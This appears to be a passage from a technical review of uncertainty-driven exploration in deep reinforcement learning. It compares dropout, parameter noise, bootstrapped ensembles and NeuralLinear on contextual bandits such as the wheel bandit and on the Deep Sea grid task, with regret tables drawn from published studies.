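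|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling that ignores the context | 25,102 | 24,048 |
| Epsilon-greedy, 5% random actions | 2,718 | 1,718 |
| Dropout sampling, fixed rate | 1,536 | 658 |
| Concrete Dropout | 1,258 | 252 |

Learning the dropout rate lowered regret by 18% in the casino task and by 62% in the mushroom task, where the agent also stopped exploring earlier. The comparison with epsilon-greedy is less informative, because that agent took 5% of its actions at random throughout and so was bound to keep accumulating regret. Collier and Urdiales Llorens report one final figure per method, without a margin of error, so the smaller gain in the casino task may be partly due to chance.

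Fixed dropout did reasonably well here despite the proof of linear regret. The agent applies the same dropout noise to all the actions it compares, which makes errors like those in the two-armed example less likely. The payouts were also far apart, at 70% and 30%, so moderate noise rarely changed the agent's choice.

### What a learned rate leaves open

Osband and colleagues acknowledged that Concrete Dropout improves the approximation as data accumulate, but pointed out that there is no guarantee of how quickly it improves or how far it remains from exact Bayesian inference. It also learns one dropout rate for each layer, not one for each action or state. The same rate therefore applies to an action the agent has tried thousands of times and one it has tried only twice, and only the learned weights can make the spreads of their estimates differ.

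Even a bound on the approximation error might not ensure low regret. *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2024) cites an earlier proof that Thompson sampling can have linear regret even when the error is bounded under a common measure of distance between distributions. But the paper also proves that, for bandits whose rewards are linear in the context, approximate versions of Thompson sampling can keep the regret rate of the exact method. Neither result shows that dropout's errors are harmless.

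Dropout also shares a weakness with NoisyNet in problems with many steps. When the estimate and its target use independent noise, uncertainty about later states does not pass back to earlier ones. Osband and colleagues considered this a deeper problem than the fixed dropout rate, because it would remain even if inference on each separate target were perfect. On Deep Sea, dropout still failed on large grids after they tuned the dropout rate and the resampling interval.

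### Dropout-DDQN on Atari

In *Efficient Exploration through Bayesian Deep Q-Networks*, Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar (2018) tested dropout sampling on four randomly chosen Atari games at a reviewer's request. They added dropout at a rate of 0.5 to double DQN (DDQN). The dropout version did worse than plain DDQN on all four games and sometimes worse than random play. In Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, its average never rose above −17 in 50 million steps, while plain DDQN averaged 18.82 after 5 million.

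They blamed the poor scores on an inadequate estimate of uncertainty. They also repeated a concern from the Bootstrapped DQN paper that in a large network trained for long enough, every mask may fit every data point, leaving many nearly identical models. The bandit with different numbers of units shows that both this problem and its opposite, a spread that stays too wide, can occur. An agent whose masks all agree would play consistently and explore too little, whereas one with too much spread would keep making random mistakes.

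The Pong result looks more like the second case. Pong gives frequent feedback and plain DDQN learns it quickly, so too little exploration probably isn't why the agent lost almost every point. Switching off half of the units before each action could easily spoil the paddle's timing. Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar scored the agents during learning, with exploration on, so the scores don't measure how well the network would have played with dropout turned off. They also tried only one dropout rate, five times the rate Gal and Ghahramani had used. The experiment is strong evidence against this setup but weaker evidence against dropout with a lower or learned rate.

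### Dropout as a warning signal

Recent studies still disagree about how well dropout measures uncertainty. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, fitted curves to data with a gap in the middle. A Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network gave higher uncertainty estimates inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while the spread of dropout's predictions stayed almost constant everywhere. In a two-dimensional version with 10,000 training points, the dropout network made large errors in a region with no training data, but the spread of its predictions there was no wider than elsewhere.

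Gal and Ghahramani had found that dropout's spread grew far from the data with ReLU units, whose output has no upper limit, but stayed bounded with tanh units, which level off. This suggests that the spread partly depends on the size of the units' outputs. ReLU outputs become large far outside the data, but in a gap between data points they need not be larger than on either side. An unvisited state between familiar ones could therefore look no more uncertain to an agent than its neighbours.

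The result was more favourable for medical images. In *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise eight findings in chest X-rays, on sets of about 138 to 137,593 images. The spread across 30 dropout masks was lower with more data at every stage of training. This is consistent with the proof about duplicated data, because the larger sets contained different X-rays, from which the network can learn features that still work under more masks. In a bandit, by contrast, most new observations of an arm repeat old ones.

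The dropout spread also helped to identify mistakes. Adding it to the network's own confidence made wrong predictions easier to separate from right ones, raising the result from 0.74 to 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A second AI system then used this information to decide whether to accept a finding or request further checks. On the less reliable findings, it made confident misdiagnoses in 8.5% of cases when given the raw numbers and in 2.7% when given a simple warning flag. Both versions used the same dropout estimates, so the improvement came from how the information was presented.

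*When to ASK* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) also used dropout as a warning signal, but in a reinforcement learning agent that had finished training. The agent crosses a frozen lake, represented as a grid with holes in the ice. Before each move, it runs its network with 100 different dropout masks to estimate its uncertainty, and if the estimate exceeds a threshold, it asks a language model for advice. The advice did not improve results on maps of the size used in training. On maps of other sizes, the agent and language model together reached a reward of 0.95 out of 1.

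Uncertainty estimates can be less accurate for a warning signal than for Thompson sampling. A warning signal works if uncertain cases generally score higher than certain ones, and designers can adjust the threshold to suit the scale of the scores. Monteiro and colleagues noted that precise calibration therefore matters less, and they tuned their thresholds separately for different settings. Thompson sampling has no such threshold. The size of the spread directly determines how often the agent tries each action, so a spread that ranks actions correctly but is three times too wide still causes needless mistakes.

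Dropout remains attractive mainly because it is simple and needs no additional networks. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) uses dropout for this reason, generating rewards from the disagreement among five dropout masks while simulated drivers train against each other. The paper names ensembles as a natural alternative to investigate. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where uncertainty guides exploration directly, uses ensembles of five to ten networks and credits them with better generalisation than dropout. Larger ensembles brought no appreciable improvement.

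## The wheel bandit: all three methods without long-term planning

Deep exploration requires a good estimate of uncertainty and a plan that spans many steps. When an agent fails on a long chain, it can be hard to tell which one it lacked. A contextual bandit removes the need for a plan, so it tests the uncertainty estimates by themselves.

In a contextual bandit, such as the casino or mushroom task, the agent sees some information, called the context, before each choice. Its choice does not affect the next context, so the agent has no later values to estimate and no Bellman update to perform. Each decision is in effect a one-step episode, so Thompson sampling requires drawing a new network at every step, although doing this ruins exploration on the chain. The agent's choices still affect what it can learn, because it sees the reward only for the action it took.

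### The benchmark and its real-data problems

*Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018) used contextual bandits to compare many ways of approximating Thompson sampling with neural networks. Every neural method used the same network, with two hidden layers of 100 units and one output per action. By default, the agent trained it after every 20 decisions, on 20 or 100 batches of 512 past observations. Each agent began by trying every action three times, whatever the context. The paper reports regret from 50 runs of each problem, scaled so that choosing at random scores 100 and perfect play scores 0.

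Most methods came in three versions. Riquelme and colleagues guessed the settings for one in advance, tuned the second on the Mushroom data set, and tuned the third on Statlog. The Mushroom problem is harsher than the one Collier and Urdiales Llorens used. Eating a safe mushroom earns 5, eating a poisonous one earns 5 or loses 35 with equal probability, and leaving a mushroom alone earns nothing. In Statlog, the agent has to identify the state of a space shuttle's radiator system from sensor readings, and one answer is correct about 80% of the time.

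On problems built from real data, all three families improved on a purely greedy network. The greedy network's mean rank among about 50 variants was 28.7, where lower is better. The best version of parameter noise reached 20.9, the best version of dropout 20.3 and the best bootstrap 22.4. But epsilon-greedy, which only adds a few random actions, reached 23.2 and so gave most of the benefit. Riquelme and colleagues found that the randomness of gradient descent alone often provided enough exploration.

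Dropout's gain may not come from exploration, because dropout was on during training as well as when the agent acted, and the benchmark has no version that used it only in training. The bootstrap also gained, but its default version trained ten networks and took about ten times as long to run as the greedy one. Its tuned versions used only two or three networks, and using more had not helped much. A linear model with exact uncertainty estimates had the best mean rank, 13.9, even though some of the data sets clearly needed a nonlinear model.

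### A wheel with a thin, valuable rim

Some of these problems need little exploration, so Riquelme and colleagues designed an artificial one in which they could adjust the need for it. In the wheel bandit, each context is a random point in a disc of radius 1, and the agent has five actions. Action 1 is safe and gives an average reward of 1.2 everywhere. The other four average 1.0, except that when the point is farther than δ from the centre, one of them averages 50. Which one depends on which quarter of the disc the point is in. The rewards have a standard deviation of 0.01 around these averages.

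The outer ring contains a fraction 1 − δ² of the contexts, which is 9.75% when δ is 0.95 and 1.99% when δ is 0.99. A wrong action earns only 0.2 less reward than the safe one, while the right action in the ring earns 48.8 more. The agent has to discover this larger reward separately in each quarter of the ring.

An agent that settles on the safe action loses 48.8 whenever a point falls in the ring. Its average regret per decision is

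48.8 × (1 − δ²)

An agent that chooses at random loses an average of 0.16 inside the ring's inner edge, because four of its five actions cost it 0.2. In the ring itself, it loses 48.8 on the safe action, 49 on each of the three wrong ones and nothing on the right one, for an average of 39.16. Its regret per decision is

0.16 × δ² + 39.16 × (1 − δ²)

At δ = 0.95, an agent stuck on the safe action has an expected regret of 4.76 per step, compared with 3.96 for an agent that chooses at random, so the stuck agent scores 120 on the benchmark's scale, where random choice scores 100. At δ = 0.99, the regrets are 0.971 and 0.936, and the stuck agent scores 104. The stuck agent does worse because it never finds the right action in the ring, while random choices find it one time in five.

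The compulsory trials at the start help little. Each risky action gets three trials in random contexts, and the chance that at least one of these 12 trials yields a reward of 50 is about 26% at δ = 0.95 and 6% at δ = 0.99. An agent that learned perfectly from these trials but never explored again would score about 112 at δ = 0.95 and 102 at δ = 0.99.

### Scores that match a stuck agent

The table gives total regret for the default version and the best-performing tuned version of each method. None of the tuning used the wheel bandit. NeuralLinear, the last method, puts an exact Bayesian linear model on top of an ordinary neural network.

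| Method | δ = 0.95, default | δ = 0.95, best tuned | δ = 0.99, default | δ = 0.99, best tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy network | 104.7 | 74.3 | 104.2 | 98.2 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 85.4 | 67.1 | 101.4 | 95.7 |
| Parameter noise | 110.1 | 38.9 | 103.2 | 88.3 |
| Dropout | 108.2 | 63.1 | 104.3 | 98.7 |
| Bootstrap | 102.6 | 62.8 | 101.8 | 87.3 |
| NeuralLinear | 11.4 | 9.6 | 52.6 | 49.6 |

At δ = 0.99, the default versions of parameter noise, dropout and the bootstrap all score between 102 and 104, as they would if they had stopped exploring after the compulsory trials. An agent acting at random could also score near 100 at this setting. But at δ = 0.95, parameter noise and dropout again score close to the 112 of an agent that never explores after those trials, and here that agent's score is 20 points away from the random agent's.

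Dropout does not keep the agent exploring indefinitely, which is slightly surprising because its spread does not shrink as data accumulate. One likely reason is that all five actions share the same hidden units, so the errors from a dropout mask partly cancel.

Tuned parameter noise is a partial exception. At δ = 0.9 it scored 18.0, against 36.6 for tuned dropout and 45.6 for the tuned bootstrap, and at δ = 0.95 it scored 38.9, far better than either. But its regret over the last 500 decisions at δ = 0.95 was still 28.8, so on average these agents were losing about as much as an agent that never finds the large reward in one quarter of the ring, which loses about 30 points. At δ = 0.99 the advantage disappeared, and parameter noise and the bootstrap were level within the margin of error.

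The successful version started with noise of standard deviation 2.6, compared with 0.01 in the default version, and its rule for adapting the noise had a much higher target. Riquelme and colleagues found the method hard to tune and sensitive to that rule. The version that ranked best on real data scored only 61.6 on the wheel at δ = 0.95, so settings that suited ordinary problems did not work well here.

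Epsilon-greedy looks weak in the table partly because of its schedule. In the default version, ε starts at 0.01 and shrinks by 0.1% after every decision, so it takes about ten random actions however long the run lasts. The two tuned versions take fewer than five. A linear model that took 5% of its actions at random throughout scored 33.1 at δ = 0.95 and 74.2 at δ = 0.99. Although it doesn't estimate uncertainty, it beat every version of parameter noise, dropout and the bootstrap at both settings.

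### Why NeuralLinear kept exploring

NeuralLinear trains its network in the usual way but doesn't use the output layer to choose actions. It takes the outputs of the last hidden layer, a list of numbers z that describes the context, and fits a separate Bayesian linear regression from z to the reward for each action. If the rows of Z hold the descriptions of all contexts in which the agent took an action, and y holds the rewards, the regression weights have a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance σ²Σ, where

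Σ = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ and μ = ΣZᵀy

Here λ sets the strength of the prior and σ² is the estimated noise in the rewards. For each decision, the agent draws one set of weights per action and takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

Suppose z is always the single number 1 and λ has its default value of 0.25. Then Σ is 1/(n + 0.25) after n trials, so it starts at 4, falls to 0.8 after one trial and is about 0.01 after a hundred. Each action has its own count, so a thousand trials of the safe action do not make the agent any surer about the others. With more features, uncertainty about an action also stays high in contexts whose features differ from those where the agent has tried it. Σ does not depend on the rewards, although the noise estimate σ² does.

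The regression also responds quickly to a rare reward, because it uses each observation immediately and one reward of 50 among rewards near 1 has a large effect. An ordinary network has to be trained on the observation again. After 10,000 decisions, a training period of 20 batches contains a given observation about once on average, so the network may take a long time to respond. Riquelme and colleagues suspect that NeuralLinear does well because it separates learning a representation from estimating uncertainty, and can therefore compute the uncertainty exactly even when the network is only partly trained.

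"Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown" calls NeuralLinear probably the best algorithm on the wheel, but simpler algorithms did better in its results at the hardest setting. A Bayesian linear model applied directly to the point's two coordinates, which ignores correlations between its weights, scored 9.0 at δ = 0.95 and 37.8 at δ = 0.99. A linear function cannot represent the ring of high rewards, but one that rises towards the right quarter of the wheel is probably enough to pick the right action there, and mistakes closer to the centre lose only 0.2 of reward each. The wheel is therefore much more a test of whether an agent keeps trying actions than of how well it models the rewards.

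### Beliefs that choose their own evidence

For the bootstrap, Riquelme and colleagues suggest that the networks mostly agreed because large rewards were so rare, and that the agent therefore kept choosing the safe action. Nearly every trial of a risky action returns about 1.0, with far too little noise to hide the difference from the safe action's 1.2. For the agent to keep exploring, at least one network must predict more than 1.2 for a risky action somewhere in the ring, but nothing in the data supports such a prediction. The researchers did not measure how much the networks disagreed, so this remains a hypothesis, though the scores are consistent with it.

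Once the networks agree, their agreement also keeps the agent from collecting the data that would correct them. In ordinary supervised learning, the data are fixed, so a method that approximates the right beliefs more closely is better. In a bandit, the agent uses its approximate beliefs to choose each action, and the resulting observation shapes its next beliefs. An agent that has taken one poor action thousands of times can have nearly exact beliefs about that action and unchanged prior beliefs about the rest. Its beliefs may then almost match the correct posterior for the data it has collected, even though its regret is already very large.

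Riquelme and colleagues demonstrated this feedback loop in linear bandits, where they could compute the exact posterior. In a problem with six actions, they ran one agent with the exact posterior and another with an approximation that ignored correlations between weights. After 500 decisions, the two agents' posteriors differed considerably. The difference was smaller when they fitted the same approximation to the exact agent's data, so the original difference came partly from the approximation and partly from the different data it had led the agent to collect.

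They then compared two ways of ignoring correlations. Suppose two weights each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. One approximation keeps both variances at 1, which allows many combinations of weights that the data have ruled out. The other reduces each variance to 0.19, the uncertainty that would remain in one weight if the other were known. With 20 actions, the narrow approximation had lower regret than the exact posterior, while the wide one did badly when the contexts had 30 dimensions because it explored too much in too many directions. On the wheel, the neural methods explored too little, so neither overestimating nor underestimating uncertainty is safer in general.

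### How a small error can cause lasting regret

*Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) studies both kinds of error in bandits without contexts. In its example, two arms have average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, but the agent's prior estimates are about 0.1 and 0.9. One agent samples from a distribution 4.5 times as wide as the true posterior, and another from one 0.3 times as wide. On average over 1,000 runs of 100 decisions each, both had more regret than exact Thompson sampling.

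The wide agent tried the worse arm too often, but it collected enough data to show which arm was better. The narrow agent mostly stayed with the worse arm, so even an exact posterior computed from its data would not have settled which arm was better.

Phan and colleagues also proved that keeping the approximation error below a small constant does not guarantee that an agent will stop making mistakes. They measured the error between the true posterior P and its approximation Q with a family of divergences that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, whose value depends on the order of the two distributions.

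If the bound applies to KL(P‖Q), Q can move a little probability from the correct ranking of the arms to the wrong one. Dividing the probability of the correct ranking by r produces an error of at most ln r, and the agent then picks the worse arm at least 1 − 1/r of the time. With an error of 0.1, the agent can pick the worse arm on 9.5% of decisions forever, even when the true posterior puts almost all its probability on the correct ranking. Extra exploration doesn't help, because the agent already has the data it needs.

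If the bound applies to KL(Q‖P), Q can rule out the correct ranking. Suppose the true posterior still puts 90% probability on the wrong ranking. If Q drops the other 10%, the error is only ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105, and the agent never tries the better arm again. Phan and colleagues chose a prior under which pulling the worse arm gives no information about the ranking, so the 90% never changes, the error stays at 0.105, and regret grows linearly. This closely resembles an agent on the wheel that takes only the safe action and so learns nothing about the other four actions.

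A simple remedy for this second kind of failure is to take random actions with a probability that falls towards zero, such as 1/t at step t, but slowly enough that their expected number grows without limit. Phan and colleagues proved that regret then grows more slowly than linearly, even if the approximation error is a large constant. In simulations with 50 arms, random actions lowered the regret of an ensemble of five models but did not help the agent with the overly wide distribution. The theorem does not cover contextual problems like the wheel, but it may explain why the benchmark's epsilon-greedy agents did so poorly. Their schedules stop after a handful of random actions, so they do not meet the theorem's requirement that exploration continue indefinitely.

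These are worst-case results, in which the approximation error falls where it does the most damage. *Optimal Regret Is Achievable with Bounded Approximate Inference Error* (2022) strengthens the negative result for Thompson sampling but stresses that it does not imply failure on average. It also proves that sub-linear regret is achievable if the divergence is controlled in both directions. None of these results establishes how large the errors of dropout, parameter noise or a small ensemble are in practice.

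### Newer results on the wheel

Researchers still use the wheel to test exploration. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits* (2025) includes it in a comparison of methods that sample from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a technique that moves through possible models in small random steps. The clearest recent progress has come from improving the idea behind NeuralLinear.

NeuralLinear ignores uncertainty about the features from the hidden layers. If the network has not yet learned to distinguish the ring from the centre, points in both places have similar features, so data from the centre can make the regression's uncertainty about the ring low. *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues, 2026) adds an estimate of the uncertainty in the earlier layers. The method measures how much each prediction would change if each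 earlier weight changed slightly, and finds the matrix A that best predicts these sensitivities from the last-layer features. It then replaces the prior covariance I of the last layer's weights with I + AᵀA. The resulting uncertainty is never lower than that of the standard method, and the regression stays the same size.

On the wheel, this method lowered regret to 4.7 at δ = 0.95 and 21.8 at δ = 0.99, averaged over ten runs. When Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues ran their own version of the standard last-layer method, it scored 12.1 and 55.8, close to NeuralLinear's 11.4 and 52.6 from 2018, so the improvement is unlikely to come from a different test setup. Variational Bayesian last layers, a 2024 method that learns the last layer's uncertainty during training, had already reached 4.8 and 24.4, and the newer method's lead over it is within the margin of error. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues did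 not rerun parameter noise, dropout or the bootstrap on the wheel.

For each draw, Vashishtha's method gives the agent's real observations random weights, adds artificial observations with randomly chosen outcomes, and trains a network on the mixture. The artificial observations cover regions the agent has not visited, so networks from different draws make different predictions there even if the real data all look the same.

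One regression test roughly reverses the wheel's layout, with data in a ring and none in the middle. Vashishtha trained ten networks per method and found that uncertainty in the middle was 8 times as high as on the data with invented observations, 4.8 times as high for an ensemble whose members differed only in the randomness of their training, and 2.2 times as high for dropout. Using invented observations also matched or beat ensembles on a set of decision tasks that included the wheel. However, someone has to choose the distribution of the invented rewards, and Vashishtha warns that in reinforcement learning a pessimistic choice would discourage the agent from ever visiting the regions it knows least about.

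## Deep Sea: one rewarded path among two to the power N

Unlike the wheel bandit, Deep Sea requires long-term planning, because the agent must make N correct moves in a row before it receives any positive reward. It also removes a shortcut in the original chain, where a network that happened to choose "right" in every state could reach the end.

### The grid

Deep Sea is a grid with N rows and N columns. The agent starts in the top left corner. At every step it drops one row and moves one column to the left or right, or stays in the first column if it tries to move left from there. The episode ends after N steps. Each move to the right gives a reward of −0.01/N, and moving right from the bottom right cell gives an additional reward of 1. Moves to the left give a reward of 0.

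The agent has to go right at every step, because after one move left it can no longer reach the last column in time. The rewarded path earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and each of the other 2^N − 1 action sequences earns zero or slightly less. At N = 50, there are about 1.1 quadrillion sequences, but they pass through only 1,275 cells. An agent that builds on what it has learned about each cell can therefore find the reward far sooner than one that tries whole sequences at random.

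The two actions are labelled 0 and 1. Which one moves the agent right varies at random from cell to cell but stays the same in every episode. The agent observes its position as a list of N² inputs, with a 1 for its current cell and 0 for all others.

### What the scrambling and the cost rule out

Because the actions are scrambled, a draw of parameter noise that raises the output for action 1 in every cell makes the agent move left in some cells and right in others. Repeating action 1 reaches the reward only if it means "right" in all N cells on the diagonal, which has a chance of about 1 in a million at N = 20. Osband and colleagues add that the scrambling prevents evolution and similar searches over whole policies from solving the task easily, which they could do on earlier chains.

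The penalty for moving right disadvantages agents that learn only from the rewards they have seen. An agent that had never found the reward would otherwise have no reason to prefer either direction. The penalty makes every move right that the agent has tried look slightly worse than a move left, so, as Störck and colleagues point out, moving left looks optimal everywhere until the agent finds the reward.

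*Efficient Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates the effect with a small experiment at N = 10. It ran three agents, including A2C, a synchronous relative of A3C, for 10,000 episodes each. Each move to the right reduced the return by 0.001, so readers can infer how often each agent went right from its total return.

| Agent | Moves to the right | Episodes with the reward |
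|---|---|---|
| Random actions (expected) | 50% | about 10 |
| DQN | about 21% | 0 |
| A2C | about 9% | 0 |
| Bootstrapped DQN | about 99% | 9,831 |

DQN and A2C did worse than random actions would have, because they learned to avoid the penalty for moving toward the reward. But the penalty is too small to deter an agent with some reason for optimism. It totals only 0.01 over the whole path, so with little discounting, an estimate of 0.02 for an untried move near the end is enough to justify taking the path, provided that the estimate propagates back to the start.

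### The 2018 comparison

In 2018, Osband and colleagues compared exploration methods on grids from N = 5 to N = 60, with five seeds per size. The ensembles had 20 members and trained for up to 500,000 episodes. Each member was a network with 20 hidden units, trained on a random half of the data.

A grid counted as learned once the average regret per episode fell below 0.9. An episode without the reward has a regret of about 0.99, so the agent needs to succeed in only about one episode in eleven. The measure therefore mainly reflects how long the agent takes to find the reward, not how reliably it returns to it.

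The plain bootstrap clearly beat epsilon-greedy but failed as the grids grew. Larger ensembles did better, although the benefit levelled off early. Only ensembles with random prior networks solved the large grids.

The epsilon-greedy agent was a weak baseline because its ε started at 0.1 and fell to zero over 2,000 episodes, but a better schedule would not have changed the overall result. Even an agent that always acts at random needs about 500,000 episodes on average to find the reward at N = 19, and that number doubles with each additional row.

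Osband and colleagues also tuned NoisyNet and dropout, with up to 50,000 episodes per run, and neither scaled to large grids. The ensembles had ten times as many episodes, which makes the comparison less even. But random actions need roughly 50,000 episodes at N = 15 or 16, so a method capable of deep exploration should have solved much larger grids within that limit.

### Why one draw per episode was not enough

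NoisyNet-DQN normally draws new noise at every step, but the search by Osband and colleagues also covered one draw per episode. Neither method scaled with either interval, so drawing noise at every step probably doesn't by itself explain NoisyNet-DQN's failure. The settings they selected for both methods used a new draw at every step.

Holding one draw for an episode makes the agent's behaviour consistent, but the draw must also favour the correct move in every cell on the diagonal. The scrambled action labels follow no pattern that a random change to the weights could match, so an agent using a single draw may be no more likely to follow the whole path than one moving at random.

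Training can make this worse for NoisyNet. The agent visits the cells near the start most often, so it has the most data there. Those data make moving left look better, and the training loss favours removing the noise from familiar estimates. The noise may therefore fade first in the cells the agent must cross to reach anything new. A high value estimate further down the diagonal could make up for this, but NoisyNet's loss does not carry uncertainty about later states back to earlier ones.

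Dropout has the same problem with later states. The penalty for moving right creates a second problem, at least in the linear model that Osband and colleagues analysed. If every observed move to the right has returned −0.0005, the learned weight is negative and no mask can produce a positive prediction, so the agent never samples a network that predicts a higher value for moving right than for moving left. A deep network can make such a prediction in cells the agent has not visited, but nothing in dropout training encourages this.

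The selected dropout setting kept each unit with probability 0.1. In a layer of 20 units, the size used for the ensemble members, this leaves two units on average and none in 12% of draws. If the dropout agent used the same network, it was probably acting almost at random. That would suggest that no setting tried in the search did much better than dithering.

### A bootstrap of zeros is all zeros

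With the plain bootstrap, one member's optimistic value estimate for a distant cell can lead the agent down the diagonal, but the method does not reliably produce such estimates. Before the agent finds the reward, its data contain only zero and small negative rewards, so no resample can contain a positive one.

Osband and colleagues illustrated this with a regression on 11 points, evenly spaced from x = −1 to x = 1. The target was 5 at the last point and 0 at the other ten. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 20 units and looked at how much the networks' predictions differed from each other outside the data. An ordinary ensemble, in which every network trained on all 11 points from its own random initial weights, showed almost no uncertainty anywhere.

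The bootstrapped ensemble's predictions varied widely to the right of the data. A standard bootstrap resample leaves out the one nonzero point about 35% of the time, so some networks are trained on data that rise at the end and others on data that are all zero. To the left, where all the nearby targets were zero, every network predicted roughly zero, even far from the data. An unvisited part of Deep Sea resembles the left side, because all the rewards near it have been zero or slightly negative.

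In 2026, Vashishtha tested resampling by itself at N = 20, using a single network. The agent never found the reward in 10,000 episodes with any seed, and neither did DQN or Bayesian DQN. The full method, which adds artificial observations to resampling, solved the task with all ten seeds.

This agent had only one network, so it lacked another source of variety in the 2018 ensembles, whose members started from different random weights. Those starting weights may explain why the plain bootstrap beat epsilon-greedy at all. Each cell has its own input, so an unvisited cell's input weights keep their random starting values while the network trains on other cells. But all cells share the later weights, so fitting zeros and small costs in visited cells can also pull the predictions for unvisited cells towards zero. On a larger grid, the agent trains longer on such data before it reaches the far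 corner.

### Rewarding the agent for rare states

Another way to encourage exploration before an agent finds a reward is to give it a bonus for reaching states it has rarely visited. Osband and colleagues added a bonus of β/√n to DQN's reward, where n is the number of earlier visits to a state. With β at 0.1, their best setting, the bonus is 0.1 when n is 1 and 0.01 when n is 100, both far more than the penalty for a move. The agent had access to the true visit counts, which a method for large problems would have to estimate. DQN with this bonus still scaled much worse than the ensembles with random prior networks for every β they tried.

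Their proposed explanation is that adding a bonus at each step overstates the uncertainty of a long path. If 20 steps have independent uncertainties of equal size, their combined standard deviation is √20, or about 4.5, times that of one step, but their bonuses add up to 20 times one bonus. The agent can therefore keep exploring long paths whose value its data have already settled.

An agent also receives a reward bonus only after visiting a state, so the bonus gives it no direct reason to try an action for the first time. Wahab and colleagues tested this by removing the rewards and costs from Deep Sea and counting how many cells each agent visited in 10,000 episodes. At N = 50, all the methods quickly reached about 300 of the 1,275 cells. RND then found few or no new ones, as did ACB, which bases its bonus on an ensemble's largest output. Bootstrapped DQN with random prior networks covered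 the whole grid at N = 30 and 35 but not at larger sizes.

Wahab and colleagues' method covered every grid. When the agent chooses an action, the method adds a bonus directly to the Q-value, based on how badly a trained network predicts the output of a fixed random one. The error is usually large for an action the agent has never tried, so the bonus applies before the first visit.

### An untested method: weight noise of a set size

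The 2018 comparison did not include Plappert and colleagues' parameter noise, which they had tested only on the unscrambled chain. Failure on large grids would not be surprising, because they expected the method to do worse where the correct action varies between states.

The closest test is in *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?* (2024). Goldie, Lu and colleagues trained a small network to replace the usual rule for updating an agent's weights. The network could add Gaussian noise to each policy weight and learned how much to add. They trained it on Deep Sea grids of sizes 4 to 26 and compared it with a version that could not add noise, using 128 seeds. Noise improved returns on larger grids and slightly reduced them on smaller ones, possibly because the agent kept exploring after it had found the reward. The learned rule also added more noise on larger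 grids, although it had no direct information about their size.

This result is encouraging for weight noise in general but is only weak evidence about Plappert and colleagues' method. Their agent discards its noise after each episode, whereas here the noise stayed in the weights and accumulated. An evolutionary search had also adjusted the rule to produce high returns on Deep Sea itself. Goldie and colleagues describe the task as choosing "right" at every step and don't mention scrambled action labels. If the labels were not scrambled, a uniform preference for one action could still have worked.

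### Deep Sea as a standard test

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) included Deep Sea in bsuite, a public set of small experiments. Each experiment targets one ability, such as memory or exploration, and no run takes more than 30 minutes. The Deep Sea experiment uses even grid sizes N from 10 to 50 and allows 10,000 episodes. An agent's score is the percentage of runs in which its average regret falls below 0.9 in fewer than 2^N episodes. From N = 14 upwards, 2^N exceeds the 10,000-episode limit, so any run that reaches the threshold counts.

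DQN failed while taking 5% of its actions at random, and A2C also failed. Bootstrapped DQN scored well and learned steadily up to N = 50, but the suite's version includes random prior networks, so the result does not show that the 2016 algorithm scales. Ensembles with fewer than ten members could not solve the large grids, and 30 members did little better than ten.

Two methods from 2026 solve large grids without random prior networks. Störck and colleagues' optimistic method started the baseline for Q-values at 100, about a hundred times the best possible return, and lowered it to 1 over the first third of training. It solved Deep Sea reliably up to N = 50 and sometimes up to N = 70. From N = 30 upwards, it did better than Bootstrapped DQN with random priors.

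Vashishtha's agent converged on the rewarded path after about 602 episodes at N = 20, compared with 5,210 for an ensemble of 20 members with random prior networks. With a larger network, it solved N = 50 in about 1,925 episodes. The artificial observations had rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which made unvisited cells look valuable. The agent continued to give them substantial weight while the real observations contained few surprises, and quickly reduced that weight once it found the reward.

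Both methods use information that the agents in the 2018 comparison did not have. They train on cells the agent has never visited, which requires a way to generate valid states, and they set their optimism according to the scale of the rewards. Generating valid states is easy in a grid, but Störck and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult when the observations are images.

### Is Deep Sea a fair test?

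Deep Sea is deterministic and has few states, and the one-hot inputs separate them perfectly. The agent therefore doesn't need to recognise similar situations, and that ability is the main reason to use a neural network. Osband and colleagues conceded in 2018 that a simple tabular algorithm might perform as well.

There is also a possible conflict of interest, because the researchers who proposed the winning method tuned the methods it was compared with. Ian Osband helped to develop Bootstrapped DQN, random prior networks, Deep Sea and bsuite, and Deep Sea favours the kind of exploration that these ensembles are designed to produce.

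Osband and colleagues answer the first objection in the bsuite paper by describing its experiments as diagnostic tests, not "a leaderboard to climb". They compare them to the MNIST digits, which served as a stepping stone to harder image recognition. If a supposedly better explorer does not improve results on a large problem, the cause could be poor exploration or something else. A small test can distinguish these causes with little compute. The suite also includes a version of Deep Sea with random transitions and noisy rewards, and *Model-Free Active Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a version in which the agent slips with probability 0.05.

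Later results reduce the concern about bias, because teams with no stake in the original ensembles have used Deep Sea to show that their own methods outperform those ensembles. Osband also co-authored the NoisyNet paper, so the 2018 comparison included an unfavourable result for one of his own methods.

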